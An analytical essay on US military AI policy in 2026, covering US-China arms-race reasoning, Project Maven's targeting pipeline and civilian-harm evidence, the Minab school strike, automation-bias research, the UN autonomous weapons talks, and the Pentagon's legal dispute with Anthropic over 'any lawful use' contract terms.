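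The result changes if racing alone is less attractive. A force that fields untested AI may lose its own aircraft to it, or start a fight that nobody wanted. Suppose this cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. Each country now prefers to limit itself if it is confident enough that the other will. Let *q* be the chance that the other side limits itself:

- Limiting: 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*
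- Racing: 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 0.5*q*

Limiting is better when *q* is above two-thirds. Hawks and doves therefore disagree partly about *q* and partly about how badly hasty AI performs, which testers can help measure.

Mutual limits can also be rational with the original numbers if the countries choose again every year and each would respond to cheating by racing from then on. A country that cheats gains one point a year until the other side notices (4 instead of 3) and loses one point a year after that (2 instead of 3). If each year matters to a government only 80 per cent as much as the year before it, the limits hold as long as the other side notices within three years, because the later losses still outweigh the early gains (0.8³ is 0.51, just over half). If it takes four years, the gains are larger and cheating is worthwhile.

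Verification therefore matters more than goodwill. The 1972 agreement that froze the numbers of American and Soviet missile launchers worked partly because both sides could count launchers from space. A ban on changing a drone's software settings would be much harder to police. Limits on things that outsiders can observe, such as large tests or where forces station their drones, are more likely to work.

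The table also treats AI as a single choice, but some military uses threaten rivals more than others. A gun that shoots down missiles makes a ship safer without threatening anyone far away. Software that finds submarines is more dangerous to stability, because some submarines carry the nuclear missiles a country would use to retaliate. A government can race to build defences like the gun without giving its rival much reason to respond. If a rival is set on conquest and would reject mutual limits on any terms, there is no dilemma, and the case for arming is much stronger.

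Annett and Giordano warn that rivals' talk of intelligentised warfare pushes US forces to adopt AI faster and can leave institutions with less patience for thorough evaluation. An official who skips tests for this reason also loses the evidence that would show whether adopting AI faster was worthwhile.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Gewirtz and Sheehan wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (September 2026) that China and the United States were not ready to slow down but still had plenty to talk about. A week later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

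Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Xi said the countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The Chinese account does not mention military AI. Trump told reporters that he and Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

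The military part comes from Bessent, who described it on television the next day. AsiaOne quotes him using three versions of the agreement:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

These versions would permit very different things. Read strictly, the first would require a person to take part every time a ship's gun fired at a missile. The last would let a general launch an operation on Monday and leave drones to choose their own targets for the rest of the week. Neither government has published a text that settles which version they agreed on, what counts as "major", or whether pressing a button to accept a machine's proposal counts as involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026)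 reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Joe Biden and Xi were more precise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Thorbecke called Bessent's version "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation", but saw more hope in Chinese companies. Of 857 Chinese model releases between 2021 and September 2026, only about 31 (3.6 per cent) came with a safety report from the developer. Several leading companies have since published safety assessments or restricted their strongest models. Thorbecke thinks such work weakens the American argument that the United States can't slow down because of China. It makes it somewhat easier to imagine China being careful, but the companies' reports cover commercial models, and the PLA may be much less cautious with its own.

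An unwritten promise that nobody can check should raise an auditor's estimate of *q* only slightly, but it is still useful for testing what officials say. Bessent insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. If he is right, American officials can't also argue that they must take people out of major military decisions because China is about to do so. Officials who make that argument should explain why they think China will break its word.

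## The arguments from scarce staff and from civilian protection

Software can do most of the work that leads up to a major military decision, even if a person takes part in every such decision. The US military's main program for this is the Maven Smart System, and people defend it with two arguments. One is that analysts can't keep up with the data that drones and satellites collect, so software has to go through it. The other is that software makes strikes more accurate, so a force that wants to spare civilians has a duty to use it. The two arguments can conflict, because a staff can use the time it saves either to check its targets or to attack more of them.

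### How Maven works

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The Maven Smart System is the project's decision-support software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describe roughly these steps:

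1. The system gathers data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as vehicles, and mark possible targets with a yellow box.
3. An analyst checks the label and decides whether the object is worth pursuing.
4. The software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it, and the user compares their distance, fuel and time to strike.
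5. The request goes up the chain of command for approval.
6. A unit attacks, and analysts use new images to judge the damage.

Users can also ask questions about the data in plain English through a large language model, which in early 2026 was Anthropic's Claude. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that the same work used to require eight or nine separate systems. People select the targets and approve the strikes, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon.

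### More pictures than people

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the video. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts (85 × 365), and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar.

No force will hire that many people, but the figure compares the number of analysts with everything the satellites photograph, not with what a commander has to find out. Much of that imagery presumably shows sea, forest and empty road. By this measure, a force that keeps buying cameras will look shorter of analysts every year, even if its task stays the same. A better claim would name the task, for example that a brigade has to find missile launchers before they move, but its analysts get through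 only a third of the images in time.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, described a different shortage, that of time for analysis. Before such software, he said, people spent 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. Much of that problem comes from databases that don't connect, which ordinary software can fix. If better connections, without any AI, cut the gathering to half the working day, each analyst would have about 17 times as long for analysis.

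### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence for the argument is an estimate that about 20 people using Maven matched a team of some 2,000. It comes from Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's CSET, whose 2024 paper explains how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the system. The corps did so through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practise finding targets, checking that they are lawful, ranking them and assigning them to units. The exercises start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets.

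Probasco wrote that the corps had matched the performance of the "time-critical targeting cell" of Operation Iraqi Freedom, the Iraq war that began in 2003. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, whereas the earlier one "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Probasco's team interviewed unnamed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023.

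The claim doesn't specify what the corps matched. It could be targets per hour, minutes from detection to firing, or the share of targets that were correct. Probasco had a decent reason to leave this out, since the paper is about how the army built the system, and details of a system in use were unsuitable for publication. But outsiders can't check the comparison without those details.

The two headcounts may also cover different jobs. The 20 people sat in the cell, while the 2,000 seem to include those who supported it from elsewhere. At least 21 companies worked on the software, and their engineers adjusted it when changing weather made the algorithms perform worse. If the corps relied on 300 such people outside the cell (an invented figure), the fair comparison would be 2,000 with 320, or about six to one instead of a hundred to one. The corps was also working on practice targets, which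 don't hide among civilians as real ones can.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco's paper for the statement that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but Probasco's comparison of 20 with 2,000 refers to numbers of staff.

A six-fold saving would still be very useful. But the army did this work in Iraq with the larger staff, so anyone who says it needs AI would have to show that it could no longer find those people, or that they would be too slow against a new enemy.

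### What people have measured since

Accuracy is the most important thing to measure, but the public figures are old. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports tests in which the software correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps's human analysts. The software did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data.

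Even those figures can support the argument from scarce staff. Suppose 100 launchers are scattered evenly through a set of images. Software that searches every image finds 60 of them, and analysts who do the same find 84. If the analysts have time for only a tenth of the images, they find about eight. The software therefore finds more whenever analysts can examine less than 71 per cent of the images (60 ÷ 84). The calculation leaves out false alarms, which matter a great deal if the detections are used to choose bombing targets.

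CSIS says that Maven has by all accounts improved dramatically since 2024, but it gives no newer accuracy rate. Most of the other numbers measure use and speed. Palantir says the number of users has doubled every six months, which would have brought it to roughly 80,000 by spring 2026. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. Neither figure comes from a published trial, and nobody seems to have publicly repeated the comparison of 20 people with 2,000.

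The department nevertheless committed to Maven in March 2026, when Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered that it become a permanent programme and wrote that it was "imperative that we invest now". The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system.

### The humanitarian argument

The legal case for accurate machines starts from the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. It requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian deaths. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Suppose a commander can destroy a launcher in two equally effective ways, one likely to kill five civilians and the other two. The commander must choose the second, which may mean using an autonomous weapon.

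Lawyers who oppose a ban on such weapons argue this way, and the United States made a similar case to the UN in 2018. A machine doesn't panic or want revenge, and it can hold its fire longer because it has no life to protect. People also reject good information. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it and shot the aircraft down, killing all 290 people aboard.

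Critics reply that the rule applies only if the machine would kill fewer people, and that a state has to show this before using it. Article 36 of the same treaty requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, which is hard to do without good tests. Supporters could say that nobody asks for such proof from a frightened young soldier. This is fair, but it only changes the standard from perfection to a comparison with soldiers, and someone still has to make that comparison.

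Besides governing the choice of weapon, the rule on precautions requires attackers to verify their targets and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If another day of surveillance would cut the expected deaths from five to one, it is a better precaution than a machine that cuts them to two.

Other critics would object even to a machine that obeyed the law better than people do. Christof Heyns, then a UN human rights investigator, argued in 2013 that a decision to kill should belong to a human being, who can understand what it means and answer for it. The objection is partly about punishment, since a court can try a commander but not a program. It also concerns what obeying the law better means, because the law forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and no data set contains the correct answers about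 which harm is excessive.

If a machine would kill two civilians instead of five, anyone making this objection has to explain why the other three should die so that a person makes the decision. Someone killed by a misdirected shell gains little from a human having fired it. But this choice arises only if no weapon under human control would spare as many civilians as the machine, and the public evidence does not yet include a clear case of that for attacks among civilians.

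### Somalia and Gaza

Civilian deaths depend on the number of strikes as well as the deaths per strike. If software halved the deaths per strike but a military used it to carry out ten times as many strikes, total deaths would be five times as high.

The US record in Somalia is a rough test of the claim that AI protects civilians. Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) used the records of Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, to compare the two years on either side of that date. The figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of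 the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 from more deaths per strike.

This does not prove that Maven made anything worse. Shortly before it arrived, Donald Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia and let lower-ranking officers approve them. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. But the data show no sign of the promised reduction in harm. Palantir told the investigators that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Pentagon could test that claim by publishing harm per strike with and without the software.

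One case shows how better detection can go wrong. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men inside died, and the third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify the people in it.

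In Gaza, Israel used Gospel to propose buildings as targets and Lavender to rank people. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, that it was wrong in about a tenth of cases, and that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each name. If the first two figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Israel disputed the report. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting in The Washington Post, think the account of seconds-long reviews was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

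This explanation puts the responsibility on people, but it doesn't help the humanitarian argument. Someone has to decide how high a person must score before becoming a target, and lowering that threshold adds less certain names. The same software can therefore support careful or careless targeting, and Israel has not published the error rates that would show which it was.

### A thousand targets in a day

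The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. The forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). CSIS calls the first figure a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven, but does not identify the earlier case it is using for comparison.

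The count does not measure accuracy, because a missile that destroys the wrong building still adds one to it. To measure accuracy, someone has to go back to the targets and find out what each building was and who was inside. In the 1991 Gulf War, analysts did not even assess the damage at most of the targets that GAO later audited.

It does not measure need either. Faster targeting, like faster planning, meets a need only where a slower staff would have missed the target. The attackers chose when to start this war, so they could prepare many of the first day's targets well in advance. The average then fell to about 400 a day. The software had presumably not slowed down, so the pace probably depended on something else, such as the supply of bombs or targets worth bombing.

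Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake and divide 24 hours by 1,000 to conclude that officers spent 86 seconds on each target. Many people work on targets at once, and some of the work was done before the war, so the count is not evidence of how carefully anyone checked the targets.

Nearly nine months later Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The strikes may still have prevented worse attacks, but to show this an official needs evidence of what Iran could no longer do.

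### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of the Iranian base next door, and Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

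Nobody seriously disputes that the data were old. The dispute is about whether AI made the mistake more likely:

- Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people, not software, in Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
- The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's report that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained warnings to check old intelligence again, which officials ignored for "expediency".
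- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Investigators found that officials missed the note, partly because their systems did not share data.
- Bloomberg reported in September that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed over-reliance on AI, along with old satellite images and staff cuts. The account comes by way of Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration.

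Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Egypt Independent reports that investigators outside Central Command submitted their findings in April. The Pentagon had not published them by late November.

These accounts are mostly compatible. People may have left a wrong entry in a database and ignored a warning about it, while the software made it easy to approve the entry along with hundreds of others. If the warnings appeared as CNN's sources say, Palantir has a fair point. But supporters also praise Maven for bringing all the relevant data onto one map, and the analyst's note apparently never reached it. To settle the matter, the Pentagon would have to publish the record of who opened the file, what the screen showed and how long they looked at it.

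Supporters can answer that better software might well have compared the old entry with a recent photograph and noticed a school, but a person could have done the same. If checking one target against a new image took 30 minutes, 50 analysts could check a thousand targets in ten hours. The United States helped to choose when the war started, so it could have made time for these checks beforehand. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

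The staff cuts in Bloomberg's account also weaken the argument from scarce staff, because a department that removes the people who check targets can't then cite their shortage as proof that it needs software. According to Erfan, the cuts had gutted an office for protecting civilians.

### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Officials often answer worries about targeting software by saying that a person reviews every proposal. This helps only if the reviewers notice errors. "Automation bias" is the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and "algorithm aversion" is the tendency to reject its correct advice.

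Kahn and colleagues tested both on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from each one's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds the cadet then received advice, some of it deliberately wrong, from what the researchers described as an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people with some university education in nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

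In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent, counting trials in which the advice was correct. For only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimate, after adjustment, that the cadets followed its advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent. This is encouraging, because the cadets resisted more than nine in ten of the AI's mistakes.

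The paper also reports that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, about the same as the civilians. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The number of trials analysed (516) is close to the number of times the cadets received any AI advice in the easier rounds (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519), so many of those counted as rejecting correct advice had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

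The test was also easier for reviewers than work with Maven. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas Maven's users see a box already drawn around the object. The cadets were also taking a short survey rather than working while tired, weeks into a war. The test could not show whether people notice things that the software fails to flag. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently very accurate, so the problem may grow as the software improves.

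Most importantly, the mistakes in the easier rounds were visible. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. If reviewers accept 8 per cent of the wrong ones, about four get through. But if 20 of the 50 are wrong because the records are out of date, the old labels will match the old photographs, and reviewers will accept all 20, along with two or three of the other 30. Reviewers can catch an error like the one at Minab only if they have newer information than the software used and time to look at it.

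### The UN conference of November 2026

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to start work on rules for autonomous weapons. About 100 states wanted legally binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to The Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

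The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules on that timetable, and any one of them could block a decision because the convention works by consensus. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

The states agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument, and left open whether it would be binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thoni, told AFP some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Thoni expects the work to separate weapons that humanitarian law already forbids from those that states may use subject to rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights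 Watch called the outcome disappointing.

The rules would probably not cover Maven in any case. The definition used in the talks covers only a single system that both selects a target and strikes it, so, as Shabibi points out, it excludes software that proposes targets to a person. A treaty on the terms the 100 states wanted could ban a drone that chooses and strikes trucks on its own without changing the targeting process behind the Minab strike.

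## How claims of necessity affect the pace of frontier AI adoption

No treaty restricts software like Maven, so the main limits on it in the United States are the law, the Pentagon's own rules and its contracts with suppliers. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum loosens the rules and the contracts. His central premise is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

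### The premise as a comparison of losses

Suppose a new model is ready, and the department can field it now or test it for eight more weeks. Let *d* be the chance that the forces suffer a loss in those weeks because they lack the model, and *D* the size of that loss. Let *f* be the chance that the model causes a failure that the extra tests would have prevented, and *F* the size of that failure. Fielding it now is better if:

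*d* × *D* > *f* × *F*

The left side counts only what the new model adds to the one already in use. The right side counts only the faults that testers would have found in eight weeks, because waiting wouldn't reveal the others. Hegseth compares slowness with misalignment in general, which doesn't settle the choice for any particular model.

For office work, he may well be right. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model would save each of a million users five minutes a week more than the old one. An eight-week delay would then lose about 670,000 hours of work, worth $33 million at $50 an hour. If the extra tests would have prevented a 1 per cent chance of a data leak costing $1 billion, skipping them has an expected cost of $10 million, so the department should skip them. The tests could be worth the delay if the chance of a leak is above 3.3 per cent, or if the new model is hardly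 faster than the old. To check, the department could time staff on ordinary tasks with both models, and count the serious faults that testers found in earlier models after the first 30 days.

Delaying an update to planning software matters most when someone is about to carry out the plans. A peacetime headquarters loses little by using last spring's model for two more months, but a headquarters at war might lose its chance to hit a missile launcher. The main risk with this software is a plausible plan with a hidden mistake. The DASH experiments compared people with and without software, but deciding whether to switch models requires comparing the new model with the old one, including how many of each model's bad plans the officers caught.

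Using a new weapon early may lead to deaths, and so may delaying it. Suppose new software for an air base's guns would save three lives from drone attacks during the eight weeks that further tests would take, and those tests would prevent a 1 per cent chance of shooting down a transport aircraft with 200 people aboard. Skipping the tests would cause two expected deaths, fewer than the three it would prevent, so the base should install the software. A base that nobody is attacking should finish the tests, because skipping them would carry the same risk and save no one. The decision depends on how often the enemy attacks, how many drones the present guns miss, and how the new software behaves with friendly aircraft nearby.

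Officials reply that delay also causes deaths, and they have good historical examples. In February 2005 US Marines in Iraq urgently asked for 1,169 vehicles designed to survive roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make such vehicles its top priority until 2007, and in the meantime bombs killed many troops in lighter ones. But other armies had already used such vehicles for decades, and commanders could count the deaths the vehicles might have prevented. An official who wants the same urgency for a new AI model should have similar evidence.

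*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". This is a fair objection to stopping while rivals continue, but a poor one to eight weeks of tests, because the forces keep their current model during that time.

Hegseth also told officials to weigh risks as if they were at war, seven weeks before the war with Iran began. The war increased the harm from delay much more for the units fighting it than for an office in Virginia. It also increased the harm that a failure in combat could do.

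### What Hegseth uses the premise to justify

The Department of War memorandum makes a supplier's ability to deliver new models within 30 days of public release a "primary procurement criterion". This favours quick suppliers over careful ones and gives faults more chances to get through. Anthropic told a court that engineers cannot update its model Claude like ordinary software and have to train a complete replacement, which the department then tests. Suppose each replacement has a 2 per cent chance of a serious fault, and testers catch nine faults in ten. The chance that a faulty model reaches the forces in a year is then 0.2 per cent with one replacement and about 2.4 per cent with twelve, even if testers catch the same share of faults when they have less time.

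Hegseth ordered Emil Michael, the research chief, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not found in a statute. The board can't waive operational tests of major weapons, because Congress requires them. But it can waive many of the department's other precautions, including the senior review of autonomous weapons, because they are in the department's own directives. Michael also receives monthly progress reports on the seven lead projects, which gives him a reason to want obstacles removed. An auditor should ask for the board's records and check whether each waiver names the rule, the project it was holding up and the harm from waiting.

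The monthly reports must include "deployment velocity", or how quickly a project gets its software to users. A manager who finds a fault and stops to fix it does worse on this measure than one who never checked for faults.

Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The clause stops a supplier from forbidding uses that the law allows. There is a good practical argument for it, since a staff that relies on four companies' models can hardly check four lists of forbidden uses in the middle of an operation. But a lawful use can still be beyond what the model can do.

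### GenAI.mil and what its user numbers mean

GenAI.mil, which gives the whole workforce access to commercial models, opened in December 2025, a month before the memorandum. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reports its growth over the six months to June. By September, more than 2 million people had used GenAI.mil in a single week, about two-thirds of the three million it is meant for.

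These counts are hard to compare. Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users in one place and only as users in another, and 1.5 million people a day would be heavier use than 2 million in a week. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, puts the most committed users at about a quarter of the weekly total.

Hegseth wants funding for AI tools to depend mainly on measures of usage and "mission impact". Usage is decent evidence that a tool is useful, provided people are free to ignore the tool. But their superiors are pushing them to use AI, much as exercises may lose money if they leave it out. The Pentagon's AI office created a task force to speed up adoption (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). Michael has encouraged staff to use the platform, and officials have boasted of writing reports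 to Congress with it (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

Even voluntary use does not measure need. Almost everyone in an office building uses the lift, including people going up one floor. To learn who needs it, someone has to switch it off and see who can't get to work. The Pentagon could similarly withdraw GenAI.mil from randomly chosen offices for two weeks and record which tasks were late or wrong. The reports to Congress might be among the late or wrong tasks, although a report may also be late because it is waiting for a decision or a signature.

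The user numbers support the 30-day rule even less, because the platform passed 1.5 million users before ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on it. OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*), but it arrived on 31 August after "months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Adding a supplier takes more work than replacing one model with its successor, so the delay doesn't clearly break the rule. But staff went without ChatGPT for about eight weeks longer than planned, and anyone who says they needed it should be able to name something that went wrong in July or August.

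### Contracts and the other lead projects

News reports on contracts with AI laboratories often give only the ceiling, which is the most the government could spend. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic for "up to $200 million", without promising to spend that much. When the Pentagon announced a $200 million agreement with OpenAI a month earlier, it had obligated just under $2 million, or 1 per cent. Later orders may have added a great deal to that. An auditor should look up the obligations to date before using a contract to judge how much the military relies on a company.

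Each lead project had to give its first demonstration, with real users, by 9 July 2026. Because managers also had to show progress every month, the department should by now have about ten sets of results for each project. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", so an auditor would want to know how many weapons reached units and whether they worked. For Agent Network, which supports planning and strikes, an auditor would want to compare results on the same problems with and without it.

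Hegseth set the same deadline for a chatbot portal and for new ways of fighting with swarms. This suggests he chose it to keep managers working quickly rather than because he expected a particular danger in July.

### How the dispute with Anthropic unfolded

The demand for "any lawful use" led to an unusually well documented argument about necessity, because both sides had to defend their positions in court. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out most of the facts.

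US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them to use it for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the defence department told the company to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them and kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

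Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

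Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it up to six months. He wrote, "We don't need it, we don't want it". Hegseth wrote that the department "must have full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose", and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The war with Iran began a day later, and Claude was reportedly still running inside Maven.

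Hegseth signed the formal label on 3 March. On 4 March Michael, who had written the risk assessment behind it, sent Amodei new contract language and said, "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal. Anthropic sued on 9 March, in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, and that the label did not fit a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. But on 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other label, which rested on a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read this law to cover anyone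 who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever their motive.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to rehear it because it had reversed similar rulings before. For now, the label under the 2018 law stands.

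### Two courts examine a necessity claim

The label was itself a claim of necessity, because the law in the California case required Hegseth to determine in writing that excluding Anthropic was "necessary to protect national security" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Lin tested that claim in much the same way an auditor would.

Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The government did not contradict this, and said its real concern was a future version that Anthropic had secretly changed. Lin found stock phrases about less intrusive measures but no sign that anyone had considered one. She also saw no emergency, because the department tests each new model and decides when to install it.

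The majority in Washington accepted more of the government's case. They pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". They thought Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. They also held that, because he needed to act quickly, he could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards.

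The majority's point about new versions is strong, because a customer that replaces its model every month has to trust the maker far more than one that keeps a well-tested model for years. But the department's own 30-day rule adds to that dependence, so Hegseth's claim that the forces need the latest models worsened the danger behind his other claim.

The unpredictability of AI is a weaker argument. At the hearing in May, Neomi Rao, one of the judges in the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The same is true of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, which the department is giving to its whole workforce, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect. In January Hegseth had told officials to accept the risks of imperfect alignment. Refusing the same risk from Anthropic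 in March was consistent with that only if something about the company made the risk greater. Michael said the reason was that the department could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that this distrust came mainly from the company's statements to the press, while the majority in Washington attributed the exclusion to the contract term Anthropic had refused.

### Can a product be both indispensable and a supply risk?

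Lin thought that Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the label, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and not a danger to it. But a product can be both, because dependence on a supplier makes its unreliability more dangerous. If a town has only one power station, it has good reason to worry when the owner talks of switching it off.

But the remedy has to suit the danger. The government could sensibly compel a supplier that might refuse certain jobs, or keep using it while finding a replacement. It would be absurd to compel a supplier to deliver more if it might secretly sabotage its product. Michael's assessment raised both fears, but the threat of compulsion makes sense only for the first. Lin's reasoning is sound on this narrower point.

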